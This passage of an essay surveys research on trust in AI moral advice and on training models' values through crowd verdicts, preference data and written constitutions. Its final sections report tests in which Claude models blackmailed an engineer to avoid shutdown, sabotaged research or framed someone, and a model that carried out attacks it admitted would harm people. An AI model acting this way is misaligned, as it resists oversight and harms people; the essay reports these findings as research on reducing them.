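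Overall, participants did not find the warm chatbot much more caring or the formal one much more capable of moral choice, but the effect of tone depended on the stakes. In the milder dilemmas, participants tended to find the warm chatbot more caring and trustworthy. In the life-or-death dilemmas, they attributed more agency and emotion to the formal one, particularly when it recommended a sacrifice.

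Zhang concludes that trust depends on whether the style fits the situation. This is plausible, since few people would want emojis in a message about which patient gets a ventilator. But the evidence is weaker for serious cases than for mild ones. Dolan reports that people rated the formal chatbot higher on agency and emotion, but someone can think a machine chooses deliberately without trusting its choices. Each of the eight combinations of tone, stakes and advice also had only about 56 people, so differences between them could be largely due to chance. And all the measures were ratings, so they don't show whether tone changes how much the advice influences people.

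To the researchers' surprise, participants attributed slightly more moral emotion to the chatbot when it accepted harm to one person to save more people than when it refused. Zhang suggests that they saw its answer as concern for the people it would save. Myers and Everett's British participants trusted advisers less for endorsing such harm, but trust is different from perceived emotion. A person can believe that an adviser cares about the people it would save and still not want to be the person harmed.

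The laptop seller's problem is mild, so a warm reply would probably gain more of her trust than a formal one, whichever buyer it favoured. A chatbot can be warm without flattering her, for example by kindly pointing out that she is about to break a promise.

### A face and a body

In *Trusting the Moral Judgments of a Robot*, Momen, De Visser and colleagues (2023) had some participants put moral questions to a humanlike robot that gave answers from the Allen Institute's Delphi, while others put them to Delphi through a web page. Both groups had to find out whether the system was morally competent and could be trusted.

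Participants rated both versions of Delphi highly for moral competence and trustworthiness, so it evidently did not need a body to earn high ratings. But they complained that it could not justify its verdicts, and they had little intention of relying on such a system in the future. People may care more about missing reasons when their task is to examine an adviser than when they are reading a single recommendation.

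The 62 US military cadets in *Robots in the moral loop* had much longer to get to know their adviser. They spent three months in a simulated command centre working alongside either a robot with a realistic face (41 cadets) or a person (21 cadets). Both advisers did the same work, such as gathering intelligence and checking targets. The cadets then faced a war dilemma with five options, ranging from saving all the civilians by sacrificing all the soldiers to the reverse.

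After the cadets had chosen, their adviser recommended in writing the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant more civilian deaths. This changed the choices of 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot adviser (49%) and 10 of the 21 with a human one (48%). The adviser then recommended the opposite, protecting civilians even if more soldiers died. Of the 30 cadets who had changed their choice, 28 changed it again, and 16 ended where they had started. About a third of all the cadets ended with a choice that protected civilians more than their first, and only one ended with a choice that protected them less.

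The study had too few cadets to show that the robot and the person were equally influential. Their percentages were nearly identical, but the difference has a margin of error of about 26 percentage points either way. The study compared the robot only with a human, not with the same AI on a screen, so it can't isolate the effect of a body. Both groups received the final advice as text, which may have made the robot's face matter less.

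Every cadet had worked with an adviser for three months, so the effect of familiarity could not be measured against a group of newcomers. Doubts about the robot's morals remained after those three months. One cadet called it "useful for intel, but I do not particularly trust it for advice". That distinction is sensible, because three months of accurate target data are weak evidence of good moral judgement. One cadet called the human adviser an idiot and another could not remember who he was, but none of the cadets with a human adviser questioned whether he was capable of moral reasoning.

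### Checking rules and making decisions

The experiments in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* changed the adviser's job. In the first four, participants read about a company where either an AI or an executive checked that the company kept to ethical standards, for example in its factories. They also read that the company had a financial reason to relax those standards, such as executive pay that depended on profits. They then rated how willing they would be to buy from the company on a seven-point scale. When the company was a bank, the score also included how appropriate they found the checking.

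| Company | Participants | AI checker | Human checker | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athletic shoes | 259 | 4.88 | 4.53 | 0.26 |
| Milk | 203 | 5.14 | 4.64 | 0.42 |
| T-shirts | 193 | 4.86 | 4.48 | 0.32 |
| Bank | 299 | 5.24 | 4.21 | 0.73 |
| Athletic shoes, nothing known about the checker | 601 with the row below | 4.85 | 4.53 | 0.21 |
| Athletic shoes, checker had put money before ethics | | 3.49 | 3.19 | 0.22 |

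The AI did better in every row, though its lead in the last two is statistically significant only when they are combined. In the bank experiment, participants thought the AI had weaker ulterior motives than the executive (3.02 against 4.36 out of 7), which accounted for part of its advantage.

In the experiment behind the last two rows, the AI kept almost exactly the same lead over the human after participants learned that it had put profit first. The lead was predicted to disappear, on the theory that people prefer an AI because they think it has no ulterior motives. The paper attributes the result to a deep-seated belief that humans are more self-interested than machines, and participants did still suspect the human more. But the bad record lowered the AI's rating by 1.36 points and the human's by 1.34, so being seen as disinterested did not protect the AI when there was evidence against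 it.

In the fifth experiment, 302 participants judged whether a human called Everett or an AI called Evalu8 would produce more ethical results for a company. The company needed someone either to apply its existing moral rules (checking) or to define rules because it had none (deciding). Participants answered on a slider from 0 to 100, with higher numbers favouring the AI. The average for checking was below 50 but close enough to count as a tie, while the average for deciding showed a clear preference for Everett. Of the participants who considered the deciding role, 52% explained their answer by saying that moral situations need a human, compared with 33% of those who considered the checking role.

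The paper concludes that people preferred the AI to a human as a checker, but only the first four experiments support this. In those, the human was a company executive with a financial reason to overlook problems. For the fifth, the researchers dropped the word "executive" in case it had influenced the earlier results, and described the temptation as the company's. The AI's lead then disappeared. The question had also changed, which may explain the result, since buying shoes differs from predicting who will behave better. But the results also fit a simpler explanation, that people prefer an AI to a human with a conflict of interest and otherwise have no clear preference.

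None of these AIs advised anyone, so applying the results to personal advice takes some guesswork. The seller could tell a chatbot that she keeps her word to her family and ask only whether her plan breaks that rule. The fifth experiment suggests that she might accept a machine in this role more readily than one that tells her what to do. (People are also more willing to consult an adviser than to let it act for them, as the refusals in Park and colleagues' study showed.)

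Checking whether she is breaking her promise still requires judgement. If her uncle has told her he may not need the laptop after all, the chatbot first has to decide whether the promise still binds her. The chatbot's apparent lack of motives is also a poor reason to trust it, because its developer may profit from keeping her happy.

### Letting the user adjust the advice

The best-known evidence on control comes from forecasting. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) let people choose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm, and rewarded them for accuracy. People chose the algorithm considerably more often if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. This also improved their forecasts, because most people's adjustments did less harm than ignoring the algorithm would have.

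The arithmetic behind this is simple. Let *h* be the share of cases people get wrong on their own, *m* the share the machine gets wrong, and *u* the share of people who use it. The average error is then

*h* − *u*(*h* − *m*).

Suppose that allowing adjustments raises the share of users to *v* but adds *c* to the error of the advice they use. Control improves accuracy overall if

*v*(*h* − *m* − *c*) > *u*(*h* − *m*).

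For example, suppose people are wrong 30% of the time and the machine 10%, and that letting people adjust the machine's answers adds 4 percentage points to its error rate. If this control raises the share of people who use the machine from 40% to 70%, the average error rate falls from 22% to 18.8%.

Nobody seems to have run a comparable test with moral advice. There is reason to expect a different result, because users can adjust a forecast by two points but can only accept or reverse a yes-or-no verdict. If the seller reverses the advice whenever she disagrees with it, she is wrong as often as she would be without it. In that case *c* equals *h* − *m*, and control attracts more users without improving accuracy.

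Letting users control the inputs is more promising. *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara and Deckers, 2019) describes an app from the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Santa Clara University. The user scores a plan for its effects on utility, rights, justice, the common good and virtue, then ranks these criteria by importance in the case. The app combines the answers and advises whether to reconsider the plan.

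If a user can see the adviser's verdict and then lower the rank of rights until she gets the answer she wants, the adviser only tells her what she wants to hear. A designer could ask her to set the ranking before she sees any verdict, and show her what changed if she alters it later. It is unknown whether people would trust such an adviser more than an ordinary chatbot.

### An adviser that only asks questions

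Lara and Deckers want to give the user a larger part than she has with advisers like Giubilini and Savulescu's. They object that once she has chosen her values, she can only accept or reject the result. She does not have to understand how it follows from her values, so if the machine broke down, she might judge little better than before she used it. Nothing encourages her to question the values she started with, either.

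Their alternative is a Socratic adviser, which starts without a list of values and gives no verdict. The user proposes an answer, the system looks for weaknesses in her argument for it, and she makes the final decision. The system can check her facts, ask what she means by a vague word, and point out a fallacy or an inconsistency. It can tell her when her view differs from common opinion or from what moral philosophers have said about the issue. It can also warn her that hunger or lack of sleep may be affecting her judgement, and help her carry out her decision.

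Suppose the seller says that she will sell to the stranger because her uncle won't mind. The adviser asks how she knows. She admits that she is guessing, because she hasn't spoken to him since they settled the price. The adviser asks what she means by "settled", because if they only discussed prices, she might still be free to change her mind. She says that she gave him her word, but that promises within a family are looser. The adviser asks whether she would think so if her uncle had backed out after finding a cheaper laptop, and she realises that she would be furious. It is past midnight by now, and the adviser suggests that she wait until morning.

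The next day, she decides to call her uncle, tell him about the other offer, and keep her promise if he still wants the laptop. The adviser helps her plan the call. It has never told her what to do, and she has found a reason she can use again when a friend needs help moving house. Critics of moral deference should therefore prefer this design to one that gives verdicts.

However, its choice of questions can affect her decision. If the adviser had asked about her rent instead of her uncle, she might have sold to the stranger. Lara and Deckers want algorithms that prevent bias towards particular values, but an adviser that points out inconsistencies already treats consistency as a value. In their own argument against leaving moral decisions to machines, they observe that someone who rejects consistency makes no logical error. Few users would object to this value, but an adviser that chooses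 the questions can still steer someone who believes she reached the conclusion by herself.

Lara (2021) argues in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* that AI could do more than human teaching to improve people morally only if it strengthens their ability to decide for themselves. Researchers could test this, but there seems to be no published trial of a Socratic adviser like the one Lara proposes. In an undated Nautilus interview, a researcher who had analysed the proposal said that some companies had approached Lara but none had brought it to market. Some older teaching programs work similarly. One presented the real case of Dax Cowart, a badly burned man who wanted to stop his treatment. It repeatedly asked users whether doctors should respect his wish, then gave them another perspective that might change their minds.

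The technical obstacle has largely gone, since anyone can now tell a chatbot to ask questions without giving its opinion. But if Krügel and colleagues are right that people welcome advice because it ends a painful choice, users may dislike an adviser that prolongs the choice. They may also misread its silence. Cheng and colleagues found that readers often took neutral replies as approval, so the seller might conclude from a few polite questions that the chatbot agreed with her. Researchers running a trial should therefore ask users what they think the adviser's opinion is, as well as how much they trust it.

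### Seeing the advice first

Helping to compare Appiah's ethical advice with GPT-4's led researcher Christian Terwiesch to stop reading "The Ethicist", a column he used to love, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Would You Trust AI for Ethical Advice?* (2026).

The experiment by Meincke and colleagues seems to show the same change in other people. Those who saw only the dilemmas chose the AI 27.4% of the time, while those who read labelled advice chose it 46.8% of the time. This difference of 19.4 percentage points is nearly three times the 6.9 points that the AI lost when the source was disclosed.

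But these were separate groups, of 219 and 211 people, so the results don't show anyone changing their mind. The groups also answered different questions, and someone can find a chatbot's answer more useful but still prefer to take the problem to a person. A better test would show people several pieces of advice and then ask whom they would consult about a new dilemma.

In four of the 20 dilemmas, participants who had read both answers chose the AI less often than those who had read neither. These dilemmas, such as whether to move someone's unattended things on a beach, were less emotional than the rest. Appiah said clearly what to do in them, while GPT-4's answers were more abstract. The researchers noticed this pattern after the study, so it needs a new test, but it would make sense, because experience should raise trust in an adviser only if the advice turns out to be good. Participants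 who encountered the absurd version of AdviceAI lost their trust in it.

It is unclear how well users can judge the quality of ethical advice for themselves. Knowledge at Wharton reports that Appiah attributes the AI's success to its persuasiveness and to a "cultural average" it found in its training, and that Terwiesch agrees. If they are right, readers may have learned mainly that GPT-4 writes well and gives advice that matches what most people think. The experiment cannot separate the substance of the advice from the quality of the writing. In the pilot study, laypeople preferred GPT-4's advice in 59.6% of choices, while MBA students were almost evenly divided, at 51.3%.

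Meincke and colleagues suggest that organisations might let people consider the arguments before revealing which came from an AI, though they recognise that this could be manipulative. It would be fairer to tell users at the start that an AI wrote some of the advice and reveal which parts afterwards. Users could then decide whether to take part, and still judge each argument without knowing whether an AI wrote it.

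The table gives the direction of each effect and the strength of the evidence for it.

| Feature | Direction of effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Warm tone | Little effect alone, more trust when stakes are low | Weak to moderate: one experiment, ratings only |
| Formal tone | Seems more capable of moral choice and concern when lives are at stake | Weak to moderate: same experiment, effect on trust less clear |
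| Humanlike body | No clear effect on trust or influence | Weak: only 62 cadets in the field study, and no comparison with the same AI on a screen |
| Checking rules instead of making decisions | More acceptance of AI | Moderate for companies, untested for personal advice |
| AI instead of an executive as checker | More willingness to buy from the company | Fairly strong: four experiments, but the human had a conflict of interest |
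| Ability to adjust the output | More use of algorithms in forecasting | Apparently untested for moral advice |
| Questions without a verdict | Unknown | Apparently no published trial |
| Reading the AI's advice first | More preference for AI | Moderate for the difference, weak for its cause, because the question also changed |

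## Training a system on values the public accepts

Changing a chatbot's tone or role doesn't change its moral views. To do that, a developer has to train the model differently. The three main ways are to train it on people's verdicts on many cases, on their choices between pairs of answers, or on a written list of principles. The choice of method matters because the same public can support opposite advice depending on what the developer asks.

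### Learning from a crowd's judgements

The Allen Institute's Delphi learned from verdicts on cases. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025) describes how the team started with a language model already trained on common-sense questions. Moral judgement needs this kind of knowledge. For example, someone who knows nothing about live wires can't see what is wrong with asking a child to touch an electric socket with a coin. The team then trained the model on 1.7 million short judgements of everyday situations, taken from existing datasets. The judgements came from crowdworkers, most of them educated white Americans. According to an earlier paper on Delphi, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), the team used these judgements unchanged.

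Delphi responds to a short description of an act with a phrase such as "it's rude", and its response can depend on context. It classifies killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

The method follows the philosopher John Rawls's 1951 proposal to collect many people's judgements about cases and look for the patterns behind them. Jiang and colleagues preferred cases to principles partly because principles conflict, as when someone lies to spare a relative's feelings. They also wanted to keep their own values out of the model as far as possible.

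On unseen examples, Delphi matched the crowdworkers' label 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4 and 60.2% for GPT-3. Jiang and colleagues conclude that language models need explicit moral teaching. But GPT-3 rose to 82.8% when its prompt included some examples, so much of its deficit was probably unfamiliarity with how the crowdworkers labelled things. Delphi, by contrast, had trained on a huge number of judgements from the same sources as the test. The scores also measure only agreement with those crowdworkers.

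Some of Delphi's judgements were not clearly moral. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) points out that it calls drinking soy milk "bad" for someone with a soy allergy, which is medical advice, and tells a Mormon not to drink coffee, which is a religious rule. Jiang and colleagues reply that psychologists have found no clear line between moral norms and social conventions, which defends the coffee verdict better than the soy milk one.

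The public found stranger verdicts when a demonstration of Delphi went online in October 2021. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi rated spending $15, $15,000 or $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as acceptable, but not $15 billion. Visitors also got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers. Within days the site had a disclaimer, and soon afterwards users had to accept a set of terms.

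To measure bias, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 statements of human rights with 213 social groups, as in "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's answers contradicted 1.3% of the resulting statements, and about 6% of those about groups defined by wealth or class. When the statements said people *should* have the right, disagreement fell to 0.2%. Some of the apparent bias may therefore come from answers that describe the world as it is, where poor people's rights are often ignored.

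The team then collected new crowd judgements on questions that Delphi had got wrong, and the retrained version disagreed with 0.7% of the original statements. This was an improvement, but deciding which of Delphi's answers were wrong brought back the researchers' own values, which the method was meant to keep out. Rawls had similarly argued in 1971 that principles of justice must also be able to correct people's judgements. Jiang and colleagues accept this and recommend combining such principles with people's judgements.

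### Training on preferences between answers

Developers train most chatbots partly on people's preferences. People read two answers to the same request and choose the better one. The developer uses these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives every answer a score. In the standard version, the scores *r* are set so that the probability of people preferring answer A to answer B is

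1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)).

The developer then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

This procedure can turn a modest majority into nearly unanimous advice. Suppose that 60% of people prefer an answer telling the laptop seller to keep her promise and 40% prefer one telling her to take the $300, and that the chatbot originally gave each answer half the time. If *β* is the strength of the penalty, the trained chatbot's best policy is to recommend the promise in a share

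1 / (1 + (0.4/0.6)^(1/*β*))

of conversations. When *β* is 1, that share is 60%, the same as among the people. When *β* is 0.1, it is 98%. Users of the second chatbot would have no idea that four people in ten disagree with it.

When people choose between a system's answers, they judge the whole answer, including its length and manner, so their choices only partly reflect their moral views. This is one source of sycophancy. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that values enter the system through "opaque choices by crowdworkers", which makes those values hard for anyone outside the company to debate.

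### Training on a written constitution

Anthropic researchers introduced constitutional training in 2022. The model writes an answer, criticises it using a principle from a written constitution, and rewrites it. The developer then trains the model on the rewritten answers. Next, the model compares pairs of answers using the same principles, and its choices replace people's in training the reward model. Human values enter mainly through the text of the constitution, which the public can read and argue about. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* counts this as a major advantage.

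A readable principle is useful only if the model follows it. *C3AI* (2025) cites research by Kundu and colleagues in which a few general principles about the good of humanity were enough to produce a fairly harmless assistant, while specific principles gave finer control. But it reports that nobody had studied how closely a model follows a particular principle in its constitution. In its own tests, models did well on principles that told them what to avoid and worse on those that told them what to do, although people tended to prefer the second kind. A ban on deceiving relatives might therefore shape a chatbot's advice more reliably than a call to be loyal to them.

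Developers often use an AI judge to check whether answers comply with a constitution, but the judge can also miss violations when the constitution is long. *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a parent who asks a chatbot whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old. The chatbot answers that it generally is and suggests trying it for a few weeks, without mentioning a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this answer broke a rule on medical and other regulated advice when it was given only that rule, but found no violation when it was given OpenAI's whole Model Spec, which contains the rule.

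This inconsistency almost always made the judges more lenient, and in every model tested it grew with the number of rules. Prompting the judge to reason in a structured way did not reliably help, but further training and clearer rules did. So even if the public approved a rule and the company adopted it word for word, the model might still learn a weaker version of it.

### Letting the public shape the rules

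In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers used the votes to select proposals, grouped and rewrote them by hand as principles, and trained a model on them.

About half of the ideas in the public's constitution were also in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and access for people with disabilities, and its principles more often described good behaviour to promote than bad behaviour to avoid. *C3AI* found that models are worse at following principles that promote good behaviour, though this may not hold generally.

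Huang and colleagues compared a model trained on the public's values with one trained on the company's constitution. The public's model showed less bias on nine social dimensions, such as age and disability, and did equally well in language and mathematics. It also tended to reframe contentious questions in a positive way where the other model refused to answer.

OpenAI has consulted people about its Model Spec. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide on how its models should behave. They largely agreed with the Model Spec, and OpenAI adopted some changes where they disagreed. These changes can affect the models because OpenAI uses the Model Spec in training and evaluation, as *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains.

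In both exercises, the company kept a good deal of control. Anthropic's project left the rewriting to researchers, and OpenAI decided which objections to act on. A thousand people are enough to estimate what a majority thinks, but a representative sample of that size includes only about ten members of a group that makes up 1% of the population, and members of such small groups may have the most to lose from a majority's rules.

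The main results of these exercises concern agreement and the models' behaviour, and do not show a gain in public trust. Stated trust might increase, because agreement with the advice was the strongest influence on it in Myers and Everett's studies. People may also think that a system deserves more trust if the public chose its rules. However, people in the study of AI-supported writing relied on an AI less when they saw a description of its values.

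Researchers could separate these effects by giving everyone the same advice about the laptop, but telling some people that a company wrote the adviser's rules and others that the public chose them. They should also measure how much the advice influences decisions, since other labels have changed how much trust people report without much effect on what they decide.

### When majorities contradict themselves

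All these methods assume that the public has a set of values for a model to learn. But a group's majority views can be inconsistent even when each member's views are consistent. Suppose a developer asks three people about two premises, P and Q. If both are true, and nothing else is relevant, the seller ought to let her uncle have the laptop. If either is false, she may sell it to the stranger.

| | P: she made a firm promise | Q: a firm promise outweighs $100 | P and Q |
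|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority accepts each premise, but a majority also rejects the conclusion that follows from them. If a developer trains a model on the premises and has it derive the conclusion, its answer will be that the seller should keep her promise. If the developer instead trains it on people's verdicts about the case, the method used for Delphi, its answer will be that she may take the $300. The developer could truthfully claim to have followed the public with either method.

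The problem, which philosophers call the discursive dilemma, also affects procedures other than simple majority voting. In 2002, Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no procedure can do all of the following: accept any combination of consistent individual views, count everyone equally, decide each statement by the same rule using only people's views on that statement, and always produce a complete and consistent set of conclusions.

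Majority views can contradict each other even in an ordinary group. Suppose a share *a* of the public accepts each of *n* premises, and people's views on one premise are unrelated to their views on the others. Then a share *a*ⁿ accepts them all. If 60% accept each of two premises, only 36% accept both, so most people accept each premise but most don't accept the two together. With two premises, this happens whenever *a* is between 50% and about 71%, and with five premises, whenever it is between 50% and about 87%.

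Real views are often related, which can make the contradiction more or less likely. But at least 1 − *n*(1 − *a*) of the public must accept all the premises, so the contradiction is impossible if

*a* > 1 − 1/(2*n*).

That means more than 75% support for each of two premises and more than 95% for each of ten. A developer could require support that broad, but the resulting constitution would provide little guidance on the cases people argue over.

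Another way to avoid the contradiction is to stop putting every premise to the same vote. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) proposes that the public set the objectives and that experts work out the rules that serve them. In the laptop case, the public might decide how much a promise matters, and someone who knows what was said might decide whether the seller made one. But if that person finds that she made a firm promise, the verdict will be that she should keep her promise, which the majority, Ben and Carla, reject.

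### One standard, several, or an account of the disagreement

The case for a single standard is strongest for basic rights. Whether a poor person may own property should not depend on what the neighbours think. Jiang and colleagues assume this in their test of bias, which counts every denial of a right as an error, whatever the crowd believes. A single standard also gives the seller and her uncle the same account of what they owe each other. On less basic matters, however, it imposes one side's answer on everyone who disagrees.

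Delphi's mistakes abroad may seem to call for regional standards. It judges it "normal" to eat with the left hand in India and Sri Lanka, where many people find this unclean and offensive. But this is weaker evidence for regional morality than it looks. A single principle against needlessly offending people gives different advice about eating in Delhi and in Chicago, because different things give offence there. Delphi needed better information about customs, and may not have needed another set of values. (It does distinguish some customs, and judges greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek normal in France and rude in Vietnam.)

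Regional standards help when people disagree about what matters, such as how far a daughter must defer to her parents. But a region has minorities too, and a person may need protection from the local majority. The discursive dilemma can also arise in a small electorate, since Ana, Ben and Carla may live on the same street. A personal standard avoids it because each of them is consistent. But a personal adviser can slip into flattery, and the uncle has no say in the standard it follows.

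An adviser could also report the disagreement. It might tell the seller that most people think she made a promise and that most think a promise outweighs $100, but that only a minority believe both. She would then see that the dispute depends partly on what she said to her uncle, which she knows better than they do. This would restore the minority view that preference training tends to erase. It also fits a principle from Anthropic's American participants, which favours balanced information that reflects all sides.

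Someone must still decide which disagreements are worth presenting. Jiang and colleagues discuss the query "performing genocide if it creates jobs", which should not get a balanced survey of opinion. A seller who wants an answer may also be annoyed to get a range of opinions. Even so, this approach seems the best of the three for cases like hers, where reasonable people differ, as long as a shared standard protects basic rights.

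### Values and ability

Everett's conclusion distinguishes fit with human values from accuracy and consistency. Developers can to some extent train values without changing a model's general ability. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten faults, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods significantly reduced each fault while largely preserving the model's general capability, and they also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic's experiment with the public's constitution also suggests that values can be trained separately, since the two models had different principles but about the same ability in mathematics.

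A model still needs ability to apply any values it has. The larger version of Delphi was more accurate than the smaller one. It also reached 86.9% accuracy after seeing only 0.1% of its training examples, fewer than 2,000, which suggests that the training relied heavily on what the model had already learned. A chatbot that gives great weight to promises will still advise the seller badly if it fails to recognize that "we settled on $200" may have been a promise.

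A developer can bring a model's values into line with the public's without making it better at mathematics. But if the new values change the model's moral verdicts, they will usually also change its score on a moral benchmark, making it more or less accurate by an expert panel's standard. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found that consistency is easier to train on its own.

### How far value training carries over

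No developer can train a model on every situation it will meet. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied whether ethical training in one kind of situation improves a model's behaviour in another. Earlier Claude models had sometimes misbehaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of their ethical training had consisted of ordinary chats, while in these tests the models acted on their own and used software tools.

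The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it used blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of good conduct in situations like the tests | 15% |
| Similar examples, with more reasoning about ethics | About 3% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 1% or less |
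| The same advice without a final rewriting | 19% |

The model learned little from examples of good conduct alone, even though they closely resembled the tests. Selecting the examples by their scores from Anthropic's own preference model worked even worse. The model learned more when the examples included the reasoning behind the conduct, and the most efficient training used examples in which the AI itself faced no dilemma.

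In each advice example, a user asks what to do when they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. Claude drafted and improved the question, wrote an answer, and rewrote the answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution. The bottom row of the table shows that this rewriting was crucial. Training on the advice examples matched the best result from training on test-like examples, using about 1/28 as much text, and the model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour.

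Training a system on situations like those in its tests can make the tests a poor guide to how it behaves elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this training and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations. A developer who trains an adviser on a benchmark of moral dilemmas may likewise raise the adviser's score but lose the ability to tell whether its judgement has improved.

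Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs, few of which related to blackmail. In one experiment, this cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning.

These results are impressive, but they concern conduct that almost everyone condemns. The tests don't show whether the model gave users better advice, and the values came from Anthropic's constitution, not a public vote. When people disagree about the right answer, as they do about a promise to an uncle, it is harder even to define success.

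Writing seven months later, Lindsey is less hopeful about such training in general. He reports that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who found methods that carried over to particular tests after trying others that hardly did. They also warn that their methods may become less effective as models become more capable.

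Their results also suggest that the training's effect may be narrow. In one test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Models trained on the constitution also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. The training seems to have attached the values partly to a character called Claude. If that is true outside the tests, a company that gives the model another name in an advice app could lose some of the benefit.

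### Good advice and good conduct

Training on advice improved the model's conduct, so advice and conduct are evidently connected, but a system can still give the right verdict and act against it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 frequently carried out attacks in tests, even where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people.

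This matters more as AI advisers become able to send messages and make purchases. The seller's chatbot may correctly tell her that pretending the laptop is broken to get out of the sale would be wrong. A developer would learn more by giving the chatbot a test email account, asking it to get her out of the sale, and reading what it writes to the uncle.
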